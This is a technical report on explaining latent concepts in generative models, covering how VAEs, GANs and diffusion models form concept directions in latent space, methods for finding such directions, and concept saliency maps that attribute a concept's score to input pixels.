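# Explaining latent concepts in generative models: finding which input features they depend on

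## What latent representations are and why they are hard to explain

A generative model is a neural network that learns from data, such as photographs, gene measurements or text, and produces new examples that resemble it. Many of these models represent each example with a fairly small set of internal numbers, called latent variables. The possible combinations of their values make up the model's latent space, in which each image is one point. Some directions in that space match concepts people have words for. For example, moving a point in one direction adds a smile to a face, and moving it in another adds a hat. These directions form during training without anyone specifying them, so finding out that one of them stands for "smiling" takes separate work. Explaining a latent concept means finding which features of an input, such as pixels, genes or words, push the model's representation further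 in that concept's direction.

### Encoder, latent space and generator

The simplest model with a latent space is the autoencoder. Its encoder passes an input through successively narrower layers to produce a short list of numbers, and its generator (many papers call it the decoder) expands the list back to the original size. Training adjusts both parts until the output matches the input. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, illustrates a small autoencoder with three neurons at its narrowest layer, so that every image becomes a point in three-dimensional space. One direction in that space might run from black-and-white images to colour images. Moving the point for a black-and-white image along that direction would make the generator return almost the same image in colour.

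A plain autoencoder is a poor source of new images, because nothing in its training stops the encoder from scattering its points anywhere, with gaps in between that decode to nonsense. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, deals with this by making the encoder probabilistic. For each latent variable the encoder outputs two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together they describe a bell curve of plausible values for that input. The model then draws a value z from the curve and hands it to the generator:

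z = μ + σ × ε, where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution.

Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness in ε, outside the network. For any given ε, z is a smooth function of the encoder's outputs, so training can pass gradients back through z to the encoder.

The training objective for an input x has two parts:

expected log p(x | z) − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

The left-hand term rewards the generator for giving the original input a high probability. The right-hand term penalizes the mismatch, measured by KL, between the encoder's bell curve, q(z | x), and a fixed reference distribution called the prior, p(z), which is usually a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1 in every direction. This penalty keeps the encoded inputs close to the origin. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) explains that it also makes generation work, because after training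 one can draw a random point from the prior and expect the generator to turn it into something that looks like the data.

For a single latent variable, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A latent variable that has these values for every input carries no information, so there is nothing about it to explain, but it also has zero penalty. A trained VAE may well contain some latent variables like this.

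Because of this spread, a VAE can return two different points for the same face, so anyone who wants a single latent representation of an input has to choose one. The mean is the natural choice, since it stays the same from run to run. Papers do not always specify which point they use. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, write the latent representation only as the encoder's output. They trained a VAE on CelebA, a collection of 202,593 face photographs, at 128 by 128 pixels. The encoder reduces the 49,152 colour values in each image to 400 latent variables.

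### GANs, diffusion models and language models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator but no encoder. The generator takes a random vector z, drawn from a fixed distribution, and produces an image. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. A GAN never infers z from data, as Chen points out, so a real photograph has no latent representation in a GAN until someone constructs one.

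Constructing one goes by the name of GAN inversion, and Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, survey the ways of doing it. The aim is to find the z whose generated image G(z) lies closest to the photograph x:

z* = the z that minimises the distance between G(z) and x.

One can search for z* by gradient descent, which reconstructs the image well but takes a lot of computation, or train an extra encoder to estimate it in one pass, which is quick but sometimes loses the identity of the face. *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (2022) describes this encoder as a plug-in, a third network that can be trained on the GAN's own images, where the true z is known. Because the encoder is separate from the GAN, finding that it relies on the pixels around the mouth, for example, would explain the GAN only indirectly.

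Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, learn to predict random noise that has been added to clean images in increasing amounts. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove a little at each step, usually guided by a text prompt. The "input" can therefore mean the initial noise, the partly denoised image at an intermediate step, or the prompt, and attributing a concept to one of these does not show how it depends on the others.

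"Latent space" is just as ambiguous. Schaerf goes through the candidates and finds something wrong with each:

- Any draw of the initial noise yields a sensible image, but a modest move soon jumps to a different picture, and the noise affects only the composition.
- The encoded prompt has a great deal of influence, yet a point midway between a dog and an astronomer riding a horse comes out as the interior of a room.
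- Some diffusion models work on a shrunken image, say a grid of 64 by 64 with four channels, which a VAE enlarges at the end. Many people call this grid the latent space, but it behaves more like a compressed image file.
- The denoising network's own activations differ at every step, and in the common U-Net design some of the information travels along side connections that bypass the narrowest layer.

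In a VAE or a GAN, by contrast, the latent vector determines the entire image, apart from some noise. Schaerf supports this distinction with an experiment that generates two images in parallel and copies the activations from one into the other, one layer at a time. Some layers carried the image's structure, others its content, and others its colour and surface detail, but no single layer carried all of these.

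A latent space can apparently be useful for finding concepts even if it doesn't contain the whole image. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) treats the activations of the U-Net's narrowest layer, across all denoising steps, as the latent space, and finds that adding a certain vector to them adds a smile to the face.

A language model represents one input as many vectors rather than a single point. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At every layer it computes a separate vector for each token, so one has to choose a layer and a position in the text before defining a direction. The text encoders inside image generators also produce one representation per token, and the obvious choice for summarizing the prompt can be misleading. Schaerf reports that the end-of-sentence token, where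 the text encoder CLIP gathers its summary, does not affect the final image in a diffusion model.

### The saliency map of a classifier

The standard tool for asking what a network's output depends on comes from image classification, where the difficulty with latent variables does not arise. A classifier gives an image one score per class: so much for "dog", so much for "lemon". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the case where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values,

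S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + b.

In a weighted sum of pixels, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but one can approximate it by a weighted sum near any particular image. The weights are then the derivatives ∂S/∂pᵢ at that image. A saliency map shows their absolute values pixel by pixel (for a colour image, the largest of the three colour channels) and takes a single backward pass to compute. A small change in the value of a bright pixel would change the class score a lot.

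Some early evidence suggested that these maps pick out more than noise. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, although their network was trained only on image labels, without any boxes. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose method used stronger supervision. The gap is large, but maps unrelated to the objects would hardly have done this well.

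Even for a classifier, researchers have to choose which output to differentiate. Simonyan and colleagues faced this choice in a companion technique that synthesises an image to represent a class. They maximised the raw class score rather than the final probability, because the probability of "dog" can rise just because the scores of the other classes fall. The images were less clear when they maximised the probability.

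### What is missing without labels

The recipe needs a single number to differentiate, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) call the explanation target in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*. A classifier provides several such numbers, each with a name. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, give the example of an idealised predictor for prostate cancer with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and the probability of death without it. Because both outputs have a known meaning, a doctor can ask which patient characteristics drive either one, or which drive the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment.

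For the VAE with 400 latent variables, one could differentiate each variable with respect to the pixels and get 400 saliency maps. But a map of what latent variable 17 depends on is of little use to someone who does not know what that variable represents. It might respond to smiling, or to a mix of smiling, head angle and background colour. The standard Gaussian prior gives no reason to expect each variable to match a single concept. It has the same shape however one rotates the axes, so it does not favour encoding smiling in one variable over spreading it across all 400.

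As early as 2013, Simonyan and colleagues noted that they knew which neuron in their classifier stood for which class, whereas earlier work on an unsupervised network had needed a separate set of annotated images to find the right neuron.

This problem comes from missing labels, so it arises for any network that maps inputs to a representation, including the hidden layers of an ordinary classifier. Lin and colleagues consider two ways to prevent it in training and favour neither. Forcing each latent variable to match a named concept requires concept labels for every training example, which is rarely practical. Training for disentanglement, where each latent variable should respond to one underlying factor of the data, changes the model one wanted to explain, and a person still has to work out what each variable means. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and compute a meaningful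 scalar from its representation, for instance by using a direction that example images define (a concept vector), or by using the whole representation when nobody has a concept in mind.

### Three different questions

The question "What does this latent concept depend on?" can mean at least three things, and papers that address different meanings often use the same words and similar-looking pictures.

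The question may be about inputs, such as which pixels of a photograph raise its position along the smile direction. This is a question about the encoder, and an answer assigns a number to each input feature, as a saliency map does.

Another question is how the generated image changes when the latent point moves along the smile direction. This question is about the generator, and we can answer it by comparing G(z + αv) with G(z), where v is the direction and α is the step size. When Brocki and Chung add a smile vector to a face, the features associated with smiling change and most others stay the same.

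The two answers can differ because the encoder and the generator are separate networks with separate weights. Attributes are also correlated in face data. For example, Brocki and Chung cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick". An encoder could therefore place a face along the makeup direction mostly by lip colour, while the generator also changes the eyes when the latent code moves in that direction. The two answers are especially easy to confuse in text-to-image models. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) produces maps that highlight the pixel regions each prompt token influenced. These maps look just like a classifier's saliency maps, but their pixels are the model's output and the tokens are its input.

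The remaining question is which training examples shaped the concept. This is usually called data attribution, which is easily confused with attributing a scalar to input features. One common tool is the influence function, which estimates how the model would have differed without a given training example, without retraining it. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a generated pencil drawing of the Pokémon character Pikachu. A method that scores influence on the whole picture tends to return other pencil drawings. Concept-TRAK scores influence on the character alone and returns training images of Pikachu, which is what a copyright holder would care about. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) cuts the search for influential training images to a few seconds per query, for models as large as Stable Diffusion.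 Data attribution does not identify which pixels of a new photograph the encoder responds to, and it has its own literature. This report covers how concepts depend on inputs, and the changes in outputs that serve as a check on that dependence.

The work then goes in this order:

1. Choose the latent quantity, which may be one latent variable, a direction, or the whole representation of an input.
2. Make it a scalar, so that there is something to differentiate.
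3. Attribute the scalar to the input features.
4. Move the latent quantity and see whether the generator changes the same features that the attribution picked out.
5. Test the attribution, by removing or inserting input features and by trying the method on cases where the right answer is known.

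## Finding a direction in latent space that stands for a concept

A concept vector for "smiling" in the face VAE consists of 400 numbers, one for each latent variable. If the photographs are already labelled as smiling or not, simple arithmetic on the encoder's outputs gives those numbers. Without labels, one can search for directions along which the model's images change a lot or in a recognisable way, then look at the images to work out what each direction represents.

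### Averages of labelled examples

Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, trained a cross between a VAE and a GAN on the CelebA faces. CelebA has 40 yes-or-no annotations for each photograph, such as eyeglasses, bangs or pale skin, but the model did not receive them in training. Larsen and colleagues used them only afterwards, to compute one vector per attribute:

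v = (mean of z over images with the attribute) − (mean of z over images without it).

Anything that varies in the same way in both groups, such as lighting or head angle, cancels out in the subtraction. Adding the vector for bangs to a face produced bangs with the colour and texture of that person's own hair, so moving along the direction does more than paste average bangs onto the picture.

Brocki and Chung build their concept vectors this way, using 2,000 images per attribute. They point out that the labels don't have to come with the dataset. A user can pick out images that show a concept, or cluster the latent representations and treat membership in a cluster as the concept, although someone then has to work out what the images in the cluster have in common.

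White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, measured how good such vectors are by using them as classifiers. The dot product of a face's latent representation with the smile vector gives a score, and a threshold on that score determines whether the face is classified as smiling. Averaged over the 40 CelebA attributes, these classifiers were right 86% of the time for a VAE and 84% for a GAN with an encoder, while the best network trained on the labels reached 87%. The averages are less impressive than they look, because a classifier can score well on a rare attribute by always predicting "no". Smiling is a fairer test, since about half the faces are smiling. The smile vector scored 87% in the VAE but only 68% in the GAN, so the same method can give a good concept vector in one model and a poor one in another.

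### The boundary of a linear classifier

One can also use the same labels to train a linear classifier, which fits a flat boundary (a hyperplane) in latent space with most of the smiling faces on one side and most of the others on the other. The concept vector is the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. *Concept activation vectors*, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced, apply this idea to a hidden layer of an ordinary classifier. To find the vector for "stripes", one records the layer's activations for pictures of stripes and for unrelated pictures, then takes the normal of the boundary between the two sets. One can then measure how much a small step along this vector raises the network's score for "zebra".

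The normal and the difference of means are usually different vectors. For two bell-shaped groups with the same covariance matrix Σ and means μ₊ and μ₋, the best linear boundary has the normal

Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Suppose the two groups' means differ by 1 in each of two uncorrelated latent variables with variances of 1 and 4. The difference of means is (1, 1), but the normal points along (1, 0.25) because the noisier variable is less useful for telling the groups apart. The normal is better for scoring inputs, although the difference of means may be better for moving a latent point because it describes how the groups differ.

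A GAN has no encoder, so there are no labelled photographs in its latent space to separate. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, got around this by labelling the GAN's own output. Their method, InterFaceGAN, has these steps:

1. Draw 500,000 random latent vectors, each with 512 numbers, and generate a face from each.
2. Score every face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses with a separate network trained on the CelebA annotations.
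3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Train a linear classifier on the latent vectors of 70% of these faces, and keep the other 30% for testing.

On the held-out faces, which are all clear-cut cases, accuracy ranged from 95.6% for eyeglasses to 100% for pose. Accuracy was lower on 480,000 random samples, ranging from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Some of the drop probably comes from the labels, since the scoring network makes mistakes on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones.

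The correlations between attributes are better evidence for flat boundaries. If each attribute's score is proportional to n·z, where n is the unit normal to its boundary and z comes from a standard Gaussian, then the correlation between two scores must equal the dot product of their normals. Shen and colleagues measured both. For age and gender, the dot product was 0.49 and the correlation between the scores of generated faces was 0.42. For gender and eyeglasses, the figures were 0.52 and 0.47, and for pose and smile both were close to zero. The scores therefore seem roughly linear in z, at least for these attributes in this GAN.

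Shen and colleagues found that moving a face's latent code up to 5 units from the boundary kept the person recognisable, but moving it well beyond that produced a different person. If the normal n has unit length and z is drawn from a standard normal distribution, n·z is also standard normal, so fewer than one random sample in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary.

The method also works for concepts that aren't specific to faces. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 badly generated images by hand and found a direction for image quality. Moving along this direction repaired some of the GAN's mistakes.

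### Correlated attributes

Larsen and colleagues warned that the difference of means would have trouble with attributes that tend to occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. If nearly all faces with heavy makeup also have lipstick, their average includes lipstick, so the "makeup" vector also represents lipstick.

One can estimate the size of this effect from a table of counts. Assume that each attribute adds its own fixed vector to the latent representation. The difference of means for smiling is then

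smile vector + (share of men among smiling faces − share of men among the rest) × male vector.

White reports that 17% of CelebA images show smiling men, 31% smiling women, 25% men who are not smiling and 27% women who are not smiling. Men therefore make up 35% of the smiling faces but 48% of the others, so the computed smile vector contains −0.13 times the male vector. Subtracting the smile vector to remove a smile also makes the face slightly more male. White had set up an online service that added and removed smiles, and could see this bias in its pictures.

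White corrected this by duplicating images until smiling was equally common among men and women, then recomputing the means. White did the same for smiling and having an open mouth, where the problem is much larger because 75% of smiling faces have an open mouth, compared with 23% of other faces. By the same formula, the uncorrected smile vector contains about half of the open-mouth vector. After balancing the images, White could open a mouth and add a smile separately.

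It is less clear that one should always balance the data. The link between smiling and being male in CelebA is an accident of who smiled in the photos, but people really do open their mouths when they smile. Balancing for mouth opening gives a vector for the part of a smile that does not involve opening the mouth, and different pixels may well matter for it. The vectors found with and without balancing are both valid, but they stand for different concepts, so one has to report which concept an explanation is about.

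Classifier boundaries have the same problem. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) trains linear classifiers on the encoder's outputs for CelebA, after making smiling faces equally common among the positive and negative examples of every other attribute. It also balances the male attribute to try to separate the many attributes that correlate with it. Balancing every attribute is impractical because each one doubles the number of groups to equalise, so ten attributes make 1,024 groups.

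Balancing is impossible when the confounding attribute has no label. White computed a vector from CelebA's "blurry" label and subtracted it to sharpen images, but the images also became brighter. The people who labelled the dataset had apparently been more likely to call dark photographs blurry, and CelebA has no label for brightness. White then artificially blurred a large set of photographs, encoded the blurred and original versions, and took the difference between the means. Each blurred image then has a sharp counterpart that is otherwise identical. This is probably the cleanest method for concepts that a simple computation can add to an image, but adding a smile is harder.

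### Removing one direction from another

Shen and colleagues repair the vectors after finding them, which requires no new data. Given unit normals n₁ and n₂ for two attributes, they subtract from n₁ the part that lies along n₂:

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂.

If the age direction is n₁ = (1, 0) and the eyeglasses direction is n₂ = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6, so a step of length 1 along n₁ also raises the eyeglasses score by 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × n₂ = (0.36, 0.48) from n₁ leaves (0.64, −0.48). The dot product of this vector with n₂ is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so moving along it does not affect the eyeglasses score. However, adding it once raises the age score by 0.64 instead of 1, so the same change in age takes a longer edit. The more two concept directions overlap, the less remains after the subtraction, and almost nothing remains if they are nearly identical.

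In the GAN that Shen and colleagues studied most closely, making a face older also tended to make it male. After they subtracted the gender direction, faces aged with little change in gender. They could also add glasses while holding age and gender fixed, by subtracting the part of the eyeglasses vector that lies in the plane of the age and gender vectors.

The repair failed in StyleGAN, a GAN that first converts the random vector z into an intermediate vector w. Shen and colleagues found an age direction among the w vectors that added eyeglasses as people got older, even though it was almost at right angles to the eyeglasses direction, so the projection had almost nothing to subtract. In the original space, the dot product of two normals equals the correlation of their scores because z has a standard Gaussian distribution. The w vectors have no fixed distribution, so the angle between two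 of them is a much weaker sign of whether the attributes go together. Since a dot product of zero does not prove that the concepts are separate, anyone who uses a projected vector should also look at the generated images.

### GAN directions without labels

Labels only help with concepts that somebody has thought of in advance. Finding others requires a different criterion for a good direction. Each latent variable gives a candidate direction, but it need not correspond to a single concept. *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists three other ways to find directions in a trained GAN: principal components, a closed-form factorization of the weights, and training a set of directions.

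GANSpace, by Härkönen and colleagues, uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance in a set of points, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to that, and so on. GANSpace draws many random vectors z, passes them through the early part of the generator, and runs PCA on the outputs. Running PCA on the z vectors would reveal no meaningful directions, because they are drawn from a standard Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction. A person then moves a latent point along each component and names the component after the change in the image.

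The directions with the most variance may not match individual concepts. Suppose two attributes correspond to two perpendicular directions with variance 1 each, and have a correlation of 0.5. The leading component then points halfway between them and has a variance of 1.5, while the next has a variance of 0.5. Neither component matches an attribute, and a person naming the leading one sees both attributes change together. PCA components are also always perpendicular, so they cannot match both the age and gender directions in the GAN above, because those directions had a dot product of 0.49.

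SeFa, by Shen and Zhou, needs no samples. The first layer of many generators multiplies the latent vector by a weight matrix A and adds a constant, so a step of length 1 in direction n changes the layer's output by An, whatever the starting point. SeFa finds the unit vectors n that make this change as large as possible, which are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. For example, if A multiplies one latent variable by 3 and another by 1, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and the direction of the first variable ranks first. The computation is fast but uses only the first layer, and later layers may shrink a large change to nothing or magnify a small one. As with GANSpace, a person has to look at the images and name the directions.

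Voynov and Babenko train the directions instead. They keep the generator fixed and start with a set number of candidate directions. In each training step, the generator makes one image from a random latent vector and another from the same vector after a move along one of the candidates. A second network receives both images and predicts which candidate was used and how large the move was. Training adjusts this network and the candidates together to improve the predictions. Two directions with similar effects are easy to confuse, so training tends to make their effects more distinct. But a direction that always changes the glasses and the background together is also easy to recognise, so a distinct direction need not stand for a single concept. A person names the results here too, and chooses the number of directions at the start.

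All three methods leave the naming to people, which brings back some of the labour they were meant to save. People also tend to name the most noticeable change and may overlook a fainter one that occurs with it.

### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

Much of the search for directions in diffusion models uses the activations of the U-Net's narrowest layer, which Kwon, Jeong and Uh call *h-space*. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this space has 1,280 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, or 81,920 numbers for each denoising step (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025, *SCALEX*).

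Sun and colleagues describe how Kwon and colleagues edit images by changing these activations. Each step uses the network's noise prediction twice, once to estimate the finished image and once to put back the right amount of noise for the next step. Kwon and colleagues use the altered activations only for the estimate, because using them for both would cancel out the edit. They make these changes during the early, noisy steps, then let the model continue normally. They train a separate small network to predict the shift needed for each attribute, so a person has to name the attribute beforehand.

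Yong-Hyun Park, Kwon and colleagues look for directions in h-space without naming anything. Let x be the partly denoised image at one step and h(x) the bottleneck activations. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every value in x. A singular value decomposition of J gives pairs of unit vectors that satisfy

J vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ,

where vᵢ is a direction in the space of noisy images, uᵢ is a direction in h-space, and σᵢ is the size of the effect. A small change to the image along v₁ moves the bottleneck activations further than any other change of the same size, and it moves them along u₁.

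This pairing is convenient for explaining concepts because the gradient of the score u₁·h(x) with respect to the image is σ₁v₁. The decomposition therefore gives both a latent direction and the input pattern it responds to. However, the pattern is specific to one noisy image at one step, since the Jacobian changes with the image and the step. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the full Jacobian would have more than a billion entries, so in practice one computes only the leading pairs, by repeatedly multiplying by J and its transpose.

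A direction can have a large effect on an image without standing for a concept. In *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed the vectors vᵢ for models that generate images of a given class. When they altered the latent code of a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, in ways that preserved the class, the angler in the background changed and the fish stayed almost the same. They concluded that the strongest directions mostly carry irrelevant context. After they removed these directions, clusters of the model's internal features for 1,000 images from 20 classes matched the true classes better. Their models had the class label as an input throughout, which presumably keeps the fish from changing much, so the result might be different for a model without labels. It is still a reason not to assume that the top singular vector represents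 the most important concept.

### Directions from prompts

SCALEX finds directions from text prompts, so it needs no labels and the directions don't have to be named afterwards. Zeng and colleagues give Stable Diffusion a prompt and record the h-space activations. They add a published component that lets the model generate an image in one step, so each prompt gives one vector instead of a different set of activations at every step. This takes about 1.1 seconds per prompt on a single graphics card. Subtracting the vector for "a portrait of a man" from the one for "a portrait of a woman" gives a concept direction. Adding this direction to the activations for a farmer or a scientist turned the man in the picture into a woman.

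Their main experiment concerns gender and professions. For each profession they took a neutral description, such as a doctor consulting with a patient, and made a male and a female version. Then they measured how much further the female version's vector lay from the neutral one than the male version's did. Larger gaps should go with fewer women in images from the neutral prompt, and by and large they did:

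| Profession | Gap in h-space | Images showing women |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58.33% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 11.67% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45.00% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 1.67% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 1.67% |

The chef and the doctor are in the wrong order, so the gap is a rough indicator at best. The results also depend on the wording. Using "Mr." and "Ms." instead of "male" and "female" gave results that correlated with the original ones at 0.72 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 0.50 in its larger successor, SDXL.

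A vector from a prompt represents everything the model associates with the words. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a gendered prompt may also bring in differences of age, style or background, and they count these as learned associations if they occur consistently. That is reasonable in a study of bias. For someone who wants to know which features "female" depends on, these associations confuse the result, as lipstick and makeup did earlier, and here there are no labels to balance. The method also requires the bottleneck of a U-Net, which the transformers in many newer image generators don't have.

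### Directions from differences between images

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, start from the variety of images that one prompt produces. "An image of an elf" may yield a Christmas helper or an immortal warrior, depending only on the random noise. ELROND looks for changes to the prompt's internal representation that would turn one into the other:

1. Generate 10,000 images from the same prompt, for example "A picture of a dog".
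2. Pick two of them, add noise to one, and let the model estimate the clean image.
3. Measure the squared difference between this estimate and the other image, and compute its gradient with respect to the vector that represents the word "dog".
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and break the collected gradients down into a smaller set of directions.

The last step uses either PCA or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents each gradient as a combination of a few of its many units. Adding one of the resulting directions to the vector for "dog" changes the kind of dog that appears.

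Unlike most work on unlabelled directions, ELROND includes a test with a known answer. Skierś and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on coloured squares, triangles and circles, and controlled exactly what could vary. Squares varied only in colour (three dimensions), triangles in colour and size (four), and circles in colour, size and position (six). The recovered directions covered between 94% and 97% of the true ones for all three shapes. For circles, the method also found two extra dimensions. These changed the images six to nine times as much as random directions did, so the model had apparently learned to respond to something that the dataset did not contain. A direction that matches no concept in the data can therefore still be a correct finding about the model.

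Nobody knows the true directions for SDXL, so Skierś and colleagues could only show that their directions changed the images much more than random ones of the same length. For "person", the average perceptual distance was 0.261 with their directions and 0.091 with random ones. This shows that the model is sensitive to the directions, but not that each of them has a meaning. Some had no visible effect, and others produced chaotic textures. Changing one word's vector sometimes altered other objects in the picture too.

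The number of directions is a more basic difficulty. In a distilled version of SDXL, PCA found 65 directions for "dog" and the SAE found 1,601. A person could look through 65 but would be unlikely to name 1,601 carefully. Because these directions belong to the representation of a word, they describe how the prompt controls the image and do not give a score for a new photograph. The method does not need a U-Net, however. Skierś and colleagues also found meaningful directions in Flux Schnell, a transformer-based model.

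### Borrowing directions from a GAN

GeoNaviDiff takes its directions from StyleGAN2, where some of the numbers that control individual channels already have clear, local effects on the image. Sun and colleagues use an existing method to group thousands of these channels by the changes they cause. A vision-language model or a person then keeps the groups that make sense.

To transfer a channel's effect to a diffusion model, they make two StyleGAN2 versions of a photograph, a plain reconstruction and one with the channel changed. They add the same noise to the photograph and both versions, and record the bottleneck activations of all three. The difference between the two StyleGAN2 versions isolates the edit, whereas the difference between the edited version and the photograph would also include reconstruction errors. A single network, the Navigator, then learns to predict the required shift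 for any of the chosen channels. Its inputs are the channel's change, the denoising step and the photograph's activations.

Sun and colleagues also object to adding a fixed vector in h-space. If the shift Δh is at right angles to h, then

‖h + Δh‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖Δh‖²,

so the activations always grow in length. Their length normally goes together with that of the activations on the U-Net's side connections, and earlier work had found visible artefacts when the two no longer matched. GeoNaviDiff therefore rotates the activation vector instead of adding to it, which keeps its length the same.

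On FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, the method had a Fréchet inception distance of 26.78, compared with 53.91 for the method of Kwon and colleagues and 52.64 for the best of the other competitors. This distance measures how far the statistics of a set of images are from those of a reference set. The method scored 0.76 for how selectively each control affects one factor, compared with 0.61 for the next best method. These comparisons, which the method's developers made themselves, measure the quality of edits.

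The method has two drawbacks for explanation. It can only find concepts that StyleGAN2 has already separated, so it may miss concepts specific to the diffusion model. The shift also depends on the photograph and the denoising step, so there is no longer a single vector for "smile" to use in a dot product, and an explanation has to specify the image and step it applies to.

### Comparison of the routes

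| Route | Labels needed | Access needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Examples with and without the concept | Encoder outputs | Absorbs correlated attributes |
| Normal of a linear boundary (InterFaceGAN, concept activation vectors) | Examples with and without the concept, or a network that labels generated images | Latent vectors or hidden activations | Absorbs correlated attributes, and projection does not always remove them |
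| PCA of sampled latents (GANSpace) | None, but a person names the results | Early layers of the generator | High variance need not mean a single concept |
| Eigenvectors of first-layer weights (SeFa) | None, but a person names the results | Weights of the first layer | Ignores all later layers |
| Trained directions (Voynov and Babenko) | None, but a person names the results | Gradients through the generator | Distinct directions can still mix concepts |
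| Trained shifts in h-space (Kwon and colleagues) | A named attribute | U-Net activations and training | Needs a new predictor for each attribute |
| Singular vectors of the Jacobian | None, but a person names the results | Derivatives of the U-Net's activations | Strong directions may be mere context |
| Prompt vectors (SCALEX) | A prompt for each concept | U-Net activations | Includes everything the model associates with the words |
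| Gradients between images (ELROND) | None, but a person names the results | Gradients with respect to the prompt's representation | Too many directions, some without a clear meaning |
| Transfer from StyleGAN2 (GeoNaviDiff) | None, but a person or a model filters the channels | A GAN, an encoder for it, and a U-Net | Limited to the GAN's concepts, with no single fixed vector |

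## Computing which input features raise a concept's score

With a concept vector for "smiling", one can score any photograph by how far its latent representation lies in that direction. One can then work out which pixels the score depends on. Brocki and Chung did this in 2019 and called the resulting pictures concept saliency maps. Their score replaces a classifier's class score, so attribution methods developed for classifiers also work with it. But these methods can give quite different maps of the same face, and some seemingly technical choices change what a map means.

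### Concept scores and their gradients

The procedure of Brocki and Chung has five steps:

1. Train a VAE, or take a trained one, and encode the images.
2. Compute the concept vector v, which they write as z_c, as a difference of means.
3. Encode the photograph of interest to get its latent representation z.
4. Compute the concept score, S = v · z.
5. Differentiate S with respect to every pixel value pᵢ and draw the derivatives as an image.

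Since v stays fixed in the last step, the derivative for each pixel value is

∂S/∂pᵢ = v₁ ∂z₁/∂pᵢ + v₂ ∂z₂/∂pᵢ + … + v₄₀₀ ∂z₄₀₀/∂pᵢ.

The map is therefore a sum of the saliency maps for the 400 latent variables, weighted by the concept vector. A single backward pass from S computes this sum, so nobody has to interpret the 400 maps one by one.

By the same formula, if a concept vector includes a correlated attribute, its gradient map does too. For example, White's uncorrected smile vector contained about half of the open-mouth vector, so its gradient map includes the open-mouth map at about half strength, added pixel by pixel. A different attribution method won't fix this, because those pixels do affect the score.

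A toy encoder with three inputs and two latent variables makes it easier to compare methods:

h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = relu(x₂ + x₃).

The function relu, which many networks apply after each layer, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For the concept vector (1, −0.5) and the input (2, 1, 0), both latent variables equal 1, so the score S is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. As long as both variables stay positive, S = x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, and the gradient is (1, −1.5, −0.5). A small increase in x₁ raises the score, while a small increase in x₂ or x₃ lowers it.

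### Maps of smiles, hats and eyeglasses

Brocki and Chung tried the method on their CelebA face VAE, with concept vectors from 2,000 images per attribute. They made their published maps from photographs with the highest concept scores, using Guided Backpropagation and Rectified Gradient, which both clean up the gradient.

For "wearing hat", the maps clearly highlighted the hat, but also the teeth and parts of a racket. For "smiling", Guided Backpropagation highlighted mostly the mouth and chin, while Rectified Gradient highlighted the teeth and cheeks. The maps for "eyeglasses" highlighted the correct region of the face but left the glasses dark.

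Apart from a test with squares planted in the photographs, Brocki and Chung judged the maps visually, by whether they matched intuition. They also found that images with an attribute had clearly different concept scores from images without it. That supports the concept vectors, but a score can separate the two groups well even if the map highlights the wrong pixels. The examples were also favourable, since they had high scores and came from attributes that seemed well separated. Brocki and Chung expected trouble with attributes that are subjective, such as "attractive", or a matter of degree, such as "rosy cheeks".

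The two smile maps differ even though the model, the photograph and the score are the same. Someone who saw only one map might conclude that the encoder relies on the chin or on the cheeks, depending on which map they saw.

### Cleaning up a noisy gradient

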